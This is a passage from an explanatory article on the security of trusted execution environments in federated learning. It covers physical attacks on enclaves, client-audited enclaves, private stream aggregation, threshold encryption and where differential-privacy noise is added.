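Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud server if clients trust the company that guards the building. Suppose five hospitals hire a software firm to run their federation, and the firm rents machines from a large cloud provider. The firm's staff control the software but can't access the hardware, so the enclave protects the hospitals from them unless a software-only attack such as Mior works. The protection is much weaker if the cloud provider runs the federation itself.

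De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could get the necessary access through a data-centre insider, tampering during delivery, or a legal order. DDRop needs only one short visit, after which the attacker can work entirely through software. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Large cloud companies can still make such visits difficult with locked racks, cameras and inspections, but a client cannot tell from an attestation report whether these measures are in place.

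The exclusion matters more when the attacker owns the machine. A hospital that wants to cheat can physically tamper with its own server, so attested training there is weak evidence of its honesty. The attacks in the table target server processors and provide little evidence about TrustZone on phones. But a phone's owner has unlimited time with it, and Sentinel and SLAPP both rely on assumptions that exclude serious physical tampering.

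Open networks that accept anyone with a valid attestation report are especially exposed. Chuang and colleagues tested one, the Secret Network, the blockchain that Akram and colleagues use for robust aggregation. Its enclaves all share a master key, so attacking one machine gave the researchers the key for the whole network. Someone with this key could presumably read the updates that clients send to Akram and colleagues' smart contract. The aggregation itself should still be hard to falsify, because two thirds of the nodes must agree on the result, and this requirement doesn't depend on secrecy.

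Some networks have responded by checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods, which are proving that the processor is in a trustworthy data centre and keeping a list of individual processors that may receive secrets. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes such data-centre assurance for protected virtual machines. A list would work well for five hospitals that rent known machines. It would also make a key stolen from an unlisted machine useless, provided clients check which chip signed the report. But both methods rely on whoever guards the data centre, and neither helps a server verify a machine on a dishonest client's own premises.

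### A short-lived enclave that clients audit

An enclave that stores keys and records for months gives an attacker more to steal. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) uses a short-lived enclave that can restart without any saved state.

Their system protects a form of differentially private training in which the noise in each round is correlated with the noise in earlier rounds. This reduces the total noise the model needs, but the server has to keep a record of past noise and of which clients took part. A malicious server could repeat a round with fake clients, work out the earlier noise and recover past updates. To prevent this, each round works as follows:

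1. The server loads the current training record into the enclave, with the details of the next aggregation.
2. A random selection of the participating clients audits the record through remote attestation.
3. The enclave produces proofs that the record is valid and current, and the server saves them with the new record on ordinary storage.
4. The enclave completes the aggregation only after clients have verified the proofs.

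If the host supplies an old record, the audit fails and the enclave releases nothing. The server could cheat if all the auditors worked for it, but it doesn't choose them. If 10% of clients are corrupt, the probability that eight randomly chosen auditors are all corrupt is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same figure as an example of an acceptably small failure rate. Over 10,000 rounds, the risk would add up to about 0.01%. A real system needs a more flexible rule than eight unanimous votes, because some auditors will drop out and malicious ones may reject a valid record.

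The system needs only one server with a TEE and can recover after a crash, whereas a ledger such as Nimble's stops working if most of its enclaves fail. Another option is a separate security chip with a counter, but an enclave cannot verify that the chip is in the same machine. Takagi and Hasegawa report that auditing adds a small amount of computation and communication for each client, which doesn't grow with the size of the federation.

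The design can also keep updates masked outside the enclave, as Papaya does, but an attacker who reads the mask seeds in the enclave can unmask the updates.

Client audits mainly protect against rollbacks and repeated rounds, not against broken hardware. They can't detect someone reading the enclave's memory, and their proofs depend on attestation, so a stolen attestation key could undermine them too. Because the enclave runs a small program for a short time, an attacker can steal less at any one time, but an attacker who is present in every round can keep collecting secrets.

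### Giving the enclave only the total

Individual updates are safer if the enclave can never decrypt them. *SCALE-FL* (Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues, 2026) ensures this with private stream aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server add up encrypted values over many rounds and reveals only the total.

A simplified version with the earlier weighted changes shows the idea. Clients A, B and C have the secret keys 5, −2 and 4, and the enclave has only their sum, 7:

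| Client | Weighted change | Secret key | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | 5 | 5.02 |
| B | −0.03 | −2 | −2.03 |
| C | +0.06 | 4 | 4.06 |

The server adds the three values and gets 7.05. The enclave subtracts 7, which leaves the correct total of 0.05. An attacker who breaks into the enclave learns the 7 and the 0.05, but not how much each client contributed. Real schemes must also change the masks every round, or the server could compare a client's messages over time.

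Private stream aggregation alone would reveal the exact total to the server and anyone colluding with it. In SCALE-FL, the enclave hides this total, processes it and relies on differential privacy to protect the published result. The enclave doesn't have to communicate with every client or store a key for each one. Brody and colleagues report an overhead of about 1% compared with ordinary federated learning.

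If SCALE-FL's enclave breaks, the total leaks, and it is still open to the collusion described for ShuffleFL's groups. As with masking, the enclave cannot run Krum or the median. SCALE-FL therefore resists leaks better than SEAR but cannot filter poisoned updates as SEAR does. DeTA makes a different compromise by splitting every update across several enclaves.

V-FLEX pairs enclaves with threshold encryption, which splits a decryption key among several parties and requires a minimum number of them to decrypt a message. With five parties and a threshold of three, an attacker who steals one or two shares of the key still cannot decrypt anything.

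How much this kind of encryption helps depends on what the parties decrypt. If they decrypt only the combined update, a broken enclave doesn't reveal the individual ones. Decrypting each client's update inside an enclave lets it filter out poisoned updates, but an attacker who breaks the enclave can then read the individual updates in its memory. The parties also shouldn't all keep their shares in the same type of enclave, because one attack might then work on all of them.

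### When to add the noise

Differential privacy can still limit what an attacker learns after a leak, but only if the noise is already in the data the attacker obtains. Further calculations on a noisy result cannot weaken its guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover the exact updates the enclave used to compute the result.

Suppose there are 100 clients, each client's change can be at most 1 in either direction, and the published total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. The clients or the enclave can add this noise in three ways:

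| Who adds the noise | Noise in one update | Noise in the total | What an attacker who reads the enclave gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave, after adding up the updates | 0 | 10 | Exact updates |
| Each client, enough to protect its own update | 10 | 100 | Updates with the full protection |
| Each client, a small share of the total noise | 1 | 10 | Updates with weak protection |

When each client protects its own update with noise, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of clients, because independent random values partly cancel out. With 100 clients, the noise in the total is $10 \times \sqrt{100} = 100$, which is as large as the greatest possible total, so the result would be almost useless. With a million clients, the noise would be 10,000 and the greatest possible total a million, which may be acceptable. This protection is therefore much more practical for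 large networks of phones than for a few hospitals.

Having each client add a small share of the noise works best with a method that never reveals individual updates. If clients did this in a system like SCALE-FL, an attacker who broke the enclave would see a total that already contained the full noise. If the enclave adds the noise itself, the attacker sees the exact total before the noise is added.

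Shared noise depends on honest clients, however. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that corrupted clients can reduce it. They can leave out their share or tell the attacker what it was. If $k$ of $n$ clients do this, the remaining noise is

$$\sigma_{\text{left}} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - \frac{k}{n}}$$

With 50 corrupt clients out of 100, the noise falls from 10 to about 7.1. With 99, it falls to 1, which gives the only honest client very little protection. If the designers assume that at least half the clients are honest, they can compensate by having each client add noise of about 1.4 instead of 1 from the start. The total is then at least 10 as long as that assumption holds, and about 14 if everyone is honest.

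Noise that an enclave added to earlier results still protects them if the enclave has erased both the exact updates and the noise. Correlated noise is a problem because the system needs to retain information about it for later rounds, so a leak can weaken the privacy of results published long before the attack. If the exact total in round 7 was 30 and the enclave published 42, an attacker who learns in round 12 that the earlier noise was 12 can subtract it to recover the 30.

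A fake enclave with a forged attestation report can leave out the noise it is supposed to add. Noise that clients add themselves stays in their updates whoever receives them, but its protection weakens if the attacker keeps collecting updates, because the privacy losses accumulate. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so 20 leaked updates with ε = 0.1 each have a combined limit of ε = 2. One client's data could then change the probability of any result by a factor of up to 7.4, compared with at most 1.1 for a single update.
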